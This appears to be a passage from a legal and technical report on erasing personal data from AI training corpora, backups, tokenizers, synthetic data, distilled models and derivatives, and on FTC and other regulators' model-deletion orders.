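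The same reasoning applies to other identifiers. A row number means nothing by itself, but it is personal data for a developer that can still look up the row. If the identifier is a position in a public web archive, anyone can look it up. A username or the address of a forum profile may identify Marta directly.

A keyed pseudonym is a code that the developer computes from the text and a secret key. Someone who steals or receives only the manifest can't test guesses about the text, because they don't have the key. Under *EDPS v SRB*, an auditor who receives the manifest without the key may hold anonymous data. The developer can test guesses with the key, so the entry remains personal data for the developer if Marta's text is guessable or a copy is available.

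Destroying the key would protect Marta, but if the whole manifest uses one key, the developer could no longer match other people's records to their entries. If each record has its own random key, the developer can destroy Marta's without affecting anyone else's entry. A random record number with a separate lookup table is simpler and works just as well. The developer deletes Marta's row from the table, and the number left in the manifest no longer leads to her. If the entry remains personal data, the developer needs a lawful reason to keep it, such as being able to replay the run without her post.

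### Masking data instead of deleting it

Replacing a record with a code is also a common response to erasure requests outside AI. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) examined how organisations handle these requests. Thirty-two supervisory authorities took part, contacting 7,943 controllers and receiving answers from 764. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations and 23 carried out fact-finding exercises, according to the EDPB's announcement on 18 February 2026.

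Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. More than half of the controllers were public bodies, and about 70% of all controllers received fewer than ten erasure requests a year. The results are therefore weak evidence about how AI developers behave, but the regulators' views on what counts as deletion apply to those developers too.

Many controllers anonymised data instead of deleting it, often to keep it for statistics. This is acceptable if nobody can identify the person afterwards. But several authorities found controllers that used only basic pseudonymisation or partial masking, which the EDPB says does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Some mid-sized controllers used stronger methods than some large ones.

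In the training corpus, replacing "Marta Keller" with "User 4471" would leave her phone number, which identifies her even without her name. Changing the number to "555 01XX" would leave only a hundred possible numbers. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping suggest pseudonymising scraped data where feasible, to limit the personal data that a developer uses for training. Pseudonymising is a sensible precaution for data the developer may keep, but it doesn't fulfil a valid erasure request.

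### Backups

Half of the authorities in the EDPB's survey raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no specific procedure for erasing data from them and waited for newer backups to overwrite the old ones. Many also excluded backups from erasure requests by default, without explaining why. Some had trouble deleting data from older systems or large cloud services.

The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, because backups are meant to preserve data in case of an incident such as a ransomware attack. If a company leaves a backup unchanged, it should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again, as far as possible, to any system it restores.

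Suppose the developer keeps each backup for 90 days and deletes Marta's post from its live systems on 1 September. The backup from 31 August expires on 29 November. If an attack destroys the corpus on 10 October and the August backup is the only intact copy, restoring it brings the post back. The next training run will use the post unless the developer deletes it again first.

To do that, the developer needs a list that identifies the deleted records. Record numbers are enough if the restored files use the same numbers. Otherwise, the developer can use keyed pseudonyms and store the key separately, so that the list doesn't become another plain copy of Marta's number.

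It is unclear how long a developer may wait for a backup to expire. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", and the EDPB says it may issue guidance on what this means for backups. Until then, a 90-day schedule is easier to defend than one that keeps data for years. If the developer regularly takes data from its main archive for new training runs, the archive is a working copy, even if the developer calls it a backup, and deletion requests should apply to it as they do to the live corpus.

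In its non-binding recommendations, the EDPB advises controllers to follow established standards for erasing data, check that the erasure worked and be able to prove it. It also describes good practices that some controllers already use. One is to replace the deleted data in a backup with random characters so that the rest of the backup stays intact. Another is a tool that collects a person's data from every system once the retention period ends, moves it out of employees' reach and erases it a month later.

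Replacing the characters of Marta's number would work in a backup of the raw page, and replacing its tokens with filler would work in a backup of a tokenised shard. Neither would work in a backup of a checkpoint, because no particular set of weights corresponds to the number. If a checkpoint contains her data, the developer has to delete the whole backup copy or let it expire, and must not put it back into use in the meantime.

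## Synthetic data, descendant models and other derivatives

A derivative is something new that a person or program makes from the data or from an earlier derivative, unlike a backup, which is an exact copy. For example, Marta's post becomes part of a corpus, a developer trains a model on the corpus, the model generates synthetic advertisements, and another company trains a second model on those advertisements. A duty to delete every derivative would never end, because someone can always make another from the last one.

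The number of steps between the post and an artifact is a poor guide to where the duty should stop. A compressed copy of the finished weights is several steps from the post but may still produce Marta's number, whereas a count of the forum's posts per month comes straight from the raw pages and reveals nothing about her.

### Labels and quality filters

Filtered and annotated copies are the derivatives closest to the original data. A file of labels may omit a post's text but still record that the user "martak" is selling a cello, which is itself personal data. If the developer stores the labels under the post's record number, it can delete them together with the post.

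Quality classifiers are a less obvious derivative. A developer trains one on examples of good and bad text, then uses it to score the rest of the corpus. A simple classifier may store a list of words with a weight for each, so the developer can open the file and search for "Keller" or "0142". A larger one is a neural network, and the developer has to test it for memorised text like any other model.

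Published scores can also reveal which private examples were used to filter training data. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) examines companies that use private data only to choose public data for training. One common method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. Suppose an attacker has a medical scan and wants to know whether it was in the private set. If the scan's similarity to a public image is 0.9 but that image's score is 0.7, the scan wasn't in the set, because it would have raised the score to 0.9. If the score is exactly 0.9, the scan was probably in it.

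The attacker must already have the scan. Most private images had no direct influence on the scores because they were not the closest match for any public image. Models trained only on the chosen public images also leaked, but that attack required first planting crafted images in the public pool. The experiments didn't cover text classifiers, so they don't prove that a quality filter's scores would expose Marta, but they are a reason to check the scores before publishing them.

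### Usernames in a tokenizer

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from text. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Any string that appears often enough, including a person's name, gets its own entry.

This happened in the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that OpenAI made for GPT-2. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) confirmed that it contains usernames and parts of usernames, such as "TheNitrome" from "TheNitromeFan". *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traced several of these odd tokens to a Reddit forum whose members post ever larger numbers. The token "davidjl" probably comes from a member with 163,477 posts there (Willison, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*). Another token matches the handle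 of a Bitcoin developer, who recognised it and introduced himself in the comments on an earlier post by the investigators who traced the tokens.

Other developers then reused the GPT-2 tokenizer, including its usernames, in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, whether or not they ever held the posts. Land and Bartolo found more barely trained tokens in these two models than in GPT-2 itself, probably because their training data was less like the text used to build the tokenizer. Removing a person's posts from the training corpus therefore doesn't remove her username from the tokenizer, and a model's vocabulary may contain a name in plain text even if the model hardly trained on it.

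A tokenizer's vocabulary can also reveal which datasets went into it. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) explains this with a frequency threshold. Suppose a string needs 1,000 appearances to become a token, and a username appears 950 times across the web and another 200 times in one forum's archive. If the username is in the vocabulary, the developer probably used the archive, because the web appearances alone would not have reached the threshold. A common word would pass the threshold either way, so its presence doesn't show whether the archive was used.

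*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. The best attack gave a dataset used to train the tokenizer a higher score than an unused one about 77% of the time. Anyone can try it on several commercial models, because companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can check how many tokens they are paying for. But the attack identifies whole datasets, and it is more reliable on larger ones. Marta's name appears in two posts, far too few for the name to become a token or for the attack to detect them.

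When someone's username is a token, the developer can remove it without retraining the tokenizer, which would renumber the vocabulary and leave the existing model unable to process its input correctly. The developer can keep the token's number, replace the username with a meaningless placeholder, and delete the rule that assembles the username. It should do the same for fragments that could identify the person and for longer tokens that contain the name. The tokenizer would then split the username into smaller pieces and treat other text as before. Jain and colleagues found that removing distinctive tokens can leave an unusual pattern of fragments that still points to the deleted dataset, but that pattern no longer displays anyone's name.

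### Synthetic text

Developers make synthetic text in two main ways, and the risks differ. In the first, a model rewrites real documents one by one. It might turn Marta's post into "Marta Keller has a cello for sale and can be reached on 555 0142", which changes most of the words but keeps all the personal data. A search for the original sentence would miss the rewrite, so the developer should search for the name and number separately.

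In the second, a model trained on real documents writes new ones from a general prompt, such as "write a positive film review". In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about the real data can be recovered from the synthetic text. They added test texts, called canaries, to collections of film reviews and news articles, repeating each one twelve times. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on each collection and had it write a synthetic collection of the same size. The attacker saw only the synthetic text and counted how often pairs of neighbouring words from a canary appeared in it.

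With canaries that resembled the real texts, this attack scored a used canary above an unused one 74% of the time for reviews and 68% for news. An attacker with access to the model's probabilities did so 91% of the time for reviews and 99% for news. In another comparison, a canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

Very little of the canaries' wording survived in the synthetic text. In one test, a 50-word canary shared on average 4.9 four-word sequences with the synthetic text if the model had trained on it and 4.1 if it hadn't. For eight-word sequences, both averages were 0.1. The attack therefore detected a slight shift in word frequencies and would not have revealed Marta's number.

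A random string may be well memorised but rarely appears in synthetic text, because ordinary prompts don't lead to it. For film reviews, the most detectable canaries had an ordinary beginning and an unusual end. Her post has a similar form, with "Selling my cello, call Marta Keller on" followed by seven digits, so it may be more exposed than a random string. But the researchers repeated those canaries sixteen times in a small dataset, and a post that appeared once among trillions of tokens would be far harder to detect.

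### Models trained on another model's outputs

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token or from text the teacher generates. Companies sometimes present distillation as a privacy measure because the student does not have to train on the teacher's training data.

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model (the teacher) on a million web texts and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter model (the student). The teacher could reproduce 0.33% of the texts and the student 0.07%, compared with 0.17% for a small model trained directly on them. The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the directly trained model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of these.

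A second student was trained on text that the teacher generated from the first 50 tokens of each of a million originals. It inherited 50 of the teacher's texts. Given those openings, the teacher could reproduce about 3,300 of the originals, so the synthetic dataset must have contained about 3,300 real passages word for word. The student could reproduce only about 700. A company that deletes the teacher but keeps the synthetic dataset may therefore keep more personal data than one that keeps the student instead.

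Both students had also trained on the real texts or their openings, so these figures don't show what a student learns when a record is absent. In an experiment that came closer to testing this, the researchers removed the 706 texts that the first student had memorised and repeated the distillation with the same teacher. The new student memorised four texts, none of them among the 706. This suggests that removing Marta's post from the distillation data would help even if the teacher still had her number memorised.

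It is harder to hide that a record was used in training than to keep its wording out of a student model. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could identify the teacher's training examples from the student without querying the student on those examples. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which the student attempts a question and the teacher, which has the correct answer, corrects the attempt token by token. The student never receives the answer. Across fifteen students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, an attack to detect used records scored a used record above an unused one 87.5% of the time on average.

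That attacker already has the question and the answer, and learns only that the developer used them. As with the marketplace's customer messages, that knowledge could expose someone if the records were a clinic's patient notes, but the study's medical questions came from a public dataset.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

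1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared a base model but not when they started from independent random weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found a much weaker effect without a shared base. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparable student trained on neutral numbers, and how much it typically rose in those runs.

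| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Successful runs | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Students acquire the teacher's preference partly because it changes how often the teacher picks certain numbers. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones with the same number frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Students from another model family, OLMo, acquired only 5% to 36%.

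Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile product of low-rank adapters, because it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. It also depended on the instructions that preceded the question. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the instructions used in its training, and in 13% without them. Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained all the weights, but in a much smaller model. The effect therefore doesn't require adapters, though it may be rare in practice.

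None of these experiments tested whether a name or a phone number could be passed on. A preference for cats is a single tendency that thousands of number lists can reinforce, whereas Marta's number is 23 bits of arbitrary detail from two posts. The results do undermine the common assurance that a dataset carries nothing from its source if a filter finds no forbidden words in it. But if only a tendency passes through, nobody can learn anything about Marta from it.

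### Fine-tuned, merged and quantised models

Fine-tuned, quantised and merged models start from the parent's weights, so they are much more likely than a distilled student to contain Marta's number. Fine-tuning changes the weights without clearing them first, and Liu and colleagues showed with novels that it can bring back text the parent had stopped producing. Quantisation is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, so it tends to preserve what the model has memorised too. Merging might weaken a memorised number by averaging the parent's weights with those of a model that never learned it, or might leave it intact, so a merged model needs its own extraction test.

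The law treats all three much as it treats the parent model. Nolte and colleagues argue that if personal data can be retrieved from a model, then downloading, sharing or fine-tuning that model counts as processing that data under the GDPR. On this view, the instrument marketplace would have been processing Marta's data when it fine-tuned the developer's model, even if its own customer messages never mentioned her.

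### Telling other companies about an erasure

When the developer erases Marta's data, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to notify each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If Marta asks, the developer must also tell her who the recipients are. If the developer made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that she has asked them to erase any links to the data or copies of it.

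Both are duties to inform, so the developer doesn't have to delete data held by another company. That company must decide whether it has its own duty to erase. Both duties also concern personal data, so they don't obviously extend to a company that received only a derivative from which nobody can learn anything about Marta.

Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish three ways of distributing a model. If the developer only offers it as an online service, it only has to correct its own copy. If it gave the weights to selected companies, Article 19's duty to notify recipients applies. France's CNIL would also expect the developer to send them a corrected model and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only that version. This is practical for ten business customers, though each update may be many gigabytes.

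If the developer published the weights, it can't know who has them. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. The developer might reasonably post a notice on the download page and message registered users. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that future models could include an update mechanism like ordinary software's. People could still decline the update, and someone who wanted Marta's number would have a reason to.

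### Models that nobody can trace

Graßhoff and colleagues call derived models that lack sufficient transparency or traceability "models in the dark". Companies in these supply chains typically know only the companies they deal with directly. Suppose a developer licenses its model to a host, the host fine-tunes it for a software firm, and the firm uses it to build a customer service bot for a bank. The developer probably doesn't know that the bank uses its model, and a customer who uses the bot has no reason to know about the developer.

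Marta could complain to either the developer or the bank and get an incomplete result. If the developer erases her number, the host's version may still contain it, and if the bank erases it, all the models before the bank's remain unchanged. Notices under Article 19 don't reliably solve this, because a company has to send them only when it erases the data itself. If the host receives the developer's notice and erases the number, it must inform the software firm. But if the host ignores the notice, or wrongly concludes that its version no longer contains the number, the software firm isn't notified.

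The companies further along are also the least able to check, since they usually lack the training data and may have only limited access to the model. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a company could refuse requests by arguing that it can't identify anyone in its model. They find this argument plausible under current law but think it would create a dangerous loophole if regulators accepted it too readily. A company that can't search the training data can still test the model. Once Marta Keller has supplied her number, the company can enter "call Marta Keller on" and check whether the model completes the phrase with that number.

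### A spam filter trained on a deleted model's outputs

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to delete a model because its weights contain personal data the developer had no right to use. An e-mail provider had earlier used the model to label 100,000 of its own messages as spam or not spam, and trained a small filter on the labels. The filter is a list of 50,000 words with a weight for each. It blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a set limit.

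A rule that every derivative must be deleted would cover the filter, but deleting the filter would protect nobody, because Marta's number isn't in it. The provider could probably get similar weights by having its staff label the same messages. The rule would also cover next year's filter if the provider trained it on messages this one had sorted.

If only derivatives with recoverable data must be deleted, the provider can keep the filter after checking that it contains no such data. The check matters because the filter could easily have contained some. Suppose the model had also written sample spam for the provider, and one sample contained Marta's number. The number would then be in the provider's training messages and perhaps in the filter's word list, where anyone could read it. The provider would have to delete that message and retrain the filter, which might take a few minutes.

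The broader rule is easier to justify when a company uses derivation to keep what it gained unlawfully. The company could train a large model on stolen messages, distil it, delete the teacher and keep the student. In two of the three model families that Borkar and colleagues tested, the student closed more than 80% of the gap in prediction quality between an ordinary small model and the teacher. The student might pass every extraction test while the company kept most of the benefit. Some US deletion orders guard against this by covering models built "in whole or in part" from the data.

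Erasure under the GDPR has the narrower purpose of removing a person's data, so recoverability is the better test for Marta's request. But failing to extract the data doesn't prove that it's absent, and companies shouldn't all get the same benefit of the doubt. Anyone who fine-tuned, merged or quantised a model known to contain her number should have to assume that the new version contains it too, until thorough tests suggest otherwise. The e-mail provider can check its word list directly.

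## What courts and regulators have ordered deleted

The US orders that cover models built "in whole or in part" from unlawful data come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. They require a company to destroy a model because of how the company obtained or used the training data, even if no one could recover the data from the model.

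### Five FTC orders

The FTC issued the first order in November 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data about Facebook users through an app. The company did not oppose the FTC's motion, and the *Final Order* required it to delete the data and everything it had made from the data.

The next four orders came from settlements. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used its customers' photos to train facial recognition, according to the FTC. It agreed to delete the resulting models in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, announced in 2021. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) describes the settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app for children. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated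 Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) contains the terms for Ring, which sells home security cameras. The proposed order attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) contains the terms for Edmodo, an online platform for schools.

| Company | What it had to delete besides the original data | Deadline | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
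| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | "information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came "in whole or in part" from the data | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn list of recipients within 10 days; sworn confirmation of deletion within 30 |
| Everalbum, 2021 | "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from app users; face embeddings, unless the user consented | 90 days; 30 for photos and videos from deactivated accounts | Sworn confirmation by the same dates |
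| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" children's personal information | 30 days for the personal information | Sworn confirmation |
| Ring, 2023 | "identified or reasonably identifiable" models or algorithms developed "from review and annotation" of recordings from before March 2018; face embeddings | 90 days; 30 for the recordings | Sworn confirmation within 90 days, or a sworn explanation from the chief executive if deleting a model was technically infeasible |
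| Edmodo, 2023 | Models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" data collected from children without a parent's consent or a school's authorisation | 90 days; 60 for the personal information | Sworn confirmation within 90 days |

The order set a 30-day deadline for WW and Kurbo, according to the lawyers Millar and Marshall. The FTC says a federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022.

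Small differences in an order's wording could decide which models had to be deleted. Everalbum could keep a user's face embedding (a list of numbers describing her face) if she consented, but her consent would not have let it keep a model trained on her photos. The only models covered by Ring's order were those developed from recordings that its staff had reviewed and annotated. A model trained on the same recordings without human labels would not have been covered, although Ring still had to delete the recordings.

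The words "reasonably identifiable" also favour a company with poor records. If Ring had no list of which recordings went into which model, it could argue that it couldn't reasonably identify the affected models. The exception for technical infeasibility is narrow, because a company can easily delete a file it controls. It might apply to a model already installed on customers' devices, but the order makes no exception for a model that is just expensive to replace.

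All five orders rely on the company's sworn statement as evidence of deletion. The FTC could also require Everalbum to produce records within ten days and could interview its employees. Ring had to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy and security programme, but not its deletions. Sworn statements are weak evidence, but a regulator may have little else, because nobody can inspect a file that no longer exists or prove that no copy survives.

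The WW and Kurbo order may not have led to the deletion of any model, so it shouldn't count as an example of the FTC removing an AI product from the market. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, the FTC had not alleged that the companies trained algorithms on the children's data, and nobody had identified any affected work product when the companies settled. The order still discouraged them from keeping such a model if they had one.

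### Whether the wording covers checkpoints and optimizer states

None of these orders mentions checkpoints or optimizer states, and nothing in them suggests that the drafters considered either. The Everalbum order came closest to listing the parts of a training system, because it covered face embeddings separately from models. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) noted soon afterwards that the order left open whether deletion destroyed a company's intellectual property rights or only its ability to use them, and how far the duty to delete extended to derived models.

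A later order used broader terms. In 2024 the FTC required Outlogic (formerly X-Mode), a location data broker, to delete any models, algorithms or derived data it had created from improperly collected location data, according to Covington's *FTC Announces Proposed Consent Orders Related to Location Data* (2024). The table applies the three wordings to a language model whose developer had no right to use part of its training data.

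| Artifact | Cambridge Analytica: "information or work product" | Everalbum: "models or algorithms" | Outlogic: models, algorithms or derived data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint saved after the data's first use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean checkpoint | No | No | No |
| Optimizer state saved after the data's first use | Yes | Doubtful | Probably |
| Text embeddings of the data | Yes | No | Yes |
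| Synthetic text from the model | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| Student model trained only on that text | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| Report of the model's test scores | Literally, yes | No | Arguable |

An affected checkpoint is the easiest case. It is a model because its weights can turn inputs into outputs, and the company developed it partly with the unlawful data. None of the wordings requires a model to be finished or released. A clean checkpoint from the same run falls outside all three because the data had not yet contributed to it.

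The optimizer state is harder to classify. It can't answer a prompt, so it's doubtful that it counts as a model. It isn't an algorithm in the ordinary sense either, since Adam's procedure is the same whatever the data, and the saved averages are only numbers it computes. A company under the Everalbum wording could therefore argue that it may keep a separate file of optimizer averages, including the one saved immediately after Marta's batch. This argument fails under the Cambridge Analytica wording because the averages are information that came partly from the data.

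The gap hardly matters if the aim is to deprive the company of its gains, because an optimizer state has little commercial use without its weights, but it matters more if the aim is to protect Marta.

Taken literally, though, the broadest wording covers far too much. It would include an email reporting that a model scored 91% on a test, because that information came partly from the training data. It would also include a decision to use a lower learning rate next time, if engineers made it after watching the unlawful run. A court probably wouldn't order people to forget what they had learned, but the order's wording doesn't exclude that knowledge.

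The deadlines also show that the drafters did not have large language models in mind. Training BLOOM took roughly 105 days, so a company given 90 days to delete a model that size could not train a replacement from scratch in time. If it had a full clean checkpoint from 89% of the way through the run, it could repeat the remaining 11% in about 12 days on the same hardware. The same order would therefore cause anything from a short interruption to months without a product, depending on whether the developer had kept such a checkpoint.

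### Models held by other companies

The FTC's orders have varied in how they treat third parties that received a company's data. Cambridge Analytica had to give the agency the name, address and phone number of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything made from it. A 2024 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to tell third parties that had received its data to delete any models they had trained on it, as Margot Kaminski notes in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship.

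In December 2024, the FTC proposed a milder order against the location data broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel. According to the FTC's *Gravy Analytics, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024), the brokers had to delete all historic location data and all "data products" developed from it. They could keep the location data if they had records of consent, removed identifying information or made the data non-sensitive. They also had to tell anyone who had received location data in the previous three years that the FTC thought recipients should delete it or treat it in one of those ways. The notice did not itself require the recipients to do so.

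The brokers' products included lists of mobile devices grouped by their owners' supposed traits, such as having attended a cancer charity run. The narrower Everalbum wording might not have covered these lists because they aren't models. Such a list can reveal more about a person than a model's weights do, because each device has its own entry.

### Deterrence and disproportion

Supporters of model deletion argue that deleting only the data lets a company keep most of what it gained from breaking the law, because it can still make money from the trained model. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the Everalbum order made the company forfeit "the fruits of its deception". Another commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, called the remedy "innovative and promising".

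Model deletion also avoids a recurring problem in American privacy cases, the difficulty of putting a dollar value on the harm. A court may struggle to decide how much money someone lost when a company trained a model on her photographs, but it can order the company to stop using the model without calculating that loss.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, accepts these advantages but objects that the FTC has created a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company must destroy the whole model if any of the training data was unlawful. The FTC does not have to show that the data contributed to the model's value or to any harm, or that the company knew it was breaking the law. It also does not have to weigh the model's value against the seriousness of the violation.

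The Everalbum wording would require deleting a model trained on 15 trillion tokens because Marta's post supplied fifteen of them, or one in a trillion. Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC has so far ordered model deletion only where it was plausibly proportionate. He worries more about private lawsuits. If a plaintiff with a small claim can threaten a company's most valuable model, the company may have to settle for far more than the claim is worth.

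Wilf-Townsend also rejects the usual name for the remedy, "algorithmic disgorgement". Disgorgement takes away the gains that a wrongful act caused, in proportion to those gains, but an order to delete a model requires neither proof of causation nor a calculation of gains. This criticism may help the FTC legally. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, one of the agency's main powers, did not allow it to recover past profits. As Kaminski explains in Jotwell, Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion can survive that ruling because it controls future conduct and doesn't involve money. The FTC brought the Ring case under Section 13(b) two years later, but the case settled, and when Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on whether the remedy was lawful.

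He proposes that courts first ask how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. Even if the share is small, deletion might be justified, depending on how culpable the company was, who would suffer from losing the model, and whether fine-tuning, unlearning or filtering would be enough.

Kaminski replies that measuring a model's value would bring back the difficulty that made deletion attractive. The technical evidence supports her. The most direct way to find out what some data added to a model is to train a second model without it and compare the two. A company that did this would already have the replacement that a deletion order would force it to build. Smaller experiments take less compute, but they may not predict how a large model would have turned out.

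A test based mainly on value would also reward companies for diluting unlawful data. Suppose one company trains a model on a million stolen medical records, and another trains on the same records mixed with 99 million lawful ones. The stolen records may add little to the second model's value, but each patient has suffered the same violation. A test that also considered culpability, as Wilf-Townsend suggests, would deal with the deliberate cases. His objection to deletion is convincing for accidental ones, such as a single forum post in a web-scale corpus.

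His alternatives need as much scrutiny as deletion does, because a filter leaves the data in the weights and compression can undo unlearning.

Christina Lee makes a different criticism in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, which Kaminski reviews alongside Wilf-Townsend's article. Lee thinks the FTC has been using one name for two remedies, one that responds to where the training data came from, as in Everalbum, and another that resembles a product recall and responds to what a model does to people. Rite Aid's case involved both, because the FTC objected both to how the chain gathered the data and to how it used facial recognition in its shops.

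The distinction helps decide what to delete. A recall should remove the product from use, so it gives little reason to delete an old checkpoint on an archive disk, which isn't harming shoppers. The reason to delete it is stronger when an order is based on unlawful data, because the company could resume training from the checkpoint and recover its gains. Unlike an all-or-nothing duty to destroy a model, a recall can also start with a warning or a repair and become stricter only if those fail.

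Lee also doubts that deletion penalizes the right company. The firm that misused the data may be several steps away from the one that holds the model, and customers who built lawful products on a general-purpose model could lose those products. This could happen to the instrument marketplace if a regulator ordered the base model destroyed, because the marketplace's adapter cannot produce text without it. Lee accepts that a severe enough harm could justify that result, but expects such cases to be uncommon.

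Kaminski adds that both authors underplay the FTC's loss of its power to recover money in 2021. The agency began using model deletion more often after that, and she suspects that some commissioners were building a replacement for the lost power. That would explain why the FTC included the remedy in a case like WW and Kurbo, where no one had found a model to delete.

### Fewer deletion duties in 2026

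The FTC made the Gravy Analytics order final in January 2025 (Dissent, 2025, *FTC Finalizes Order Prohibiting Gravy Analytics, Venntel from Selling Sensitive Location Data*). Since then, the agency has become less willing to require deletion. On 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. The FTC required no deletion in its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). It also required none in its settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas, which it released on the day Meador spoke.

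The OkCupid case closely resembled Everalbum's. In 2014, OkCupid gave 3 million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company that used them to train facial recognition models. Some OkCupid executives had invested in Clarifai. The settlement prohibited OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

Clarifai nevertheless deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). On 7 April 2026, it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data. Nine days later, it confirmed to the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had deleted the models. It also told her office that it had never shared the photos with third parties.

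This is a good result for the people in the photos, but it came twelve years after the transfer, and the public can't tell how complete the deletion was. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. An assurance that nobody else received the photos doesn't show whether customers received models trained on them.

In May 2026 the FTC finalised a settlement with another location data broker, Kochava. *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, written by three former federal officials in the Yale Journal on Regulation, criticises the settlement's limits on keeping data. The Outlogic order required the company to delete each type of data once it was no longer needed for its original purpose, and banned indefinite storage. The Kochava settlement requires a timetable for deletion but sets no such limit on its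 length. An AI developer that settled on the same terms could comply by scheduling its old training data for deletion in twenty years and keeping to that schedule.

The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026 it ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed the personal information of more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

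The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy reported that the agency has already set aside one order on this basis, against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. Reopening the five orders in the first table could relieve those companies of continuing duties, but it wouldn't restore any model they had already destroyed.

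### Data protection cases outside the United States

In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay to destroy a model it had built for Apple to score how likely customers were to have too little money in their accounts. Alipay had built the model using data about roughly 40 million people, which Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had sent it without their valid consent. The commission fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won.

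Wilf-Townsend's objection has little force here. Kakao Pay's customer data was the basis of the model rather than a tiny part of a larger collection, and the model's only purpose was to judge such customers. Destroying the model also left Alipay's payment business intact.

Ireland's case against the social network X ended with restrictions on X's use of data. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the company from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. The proceedings ended on 4 September, when X made that commitment permanent.

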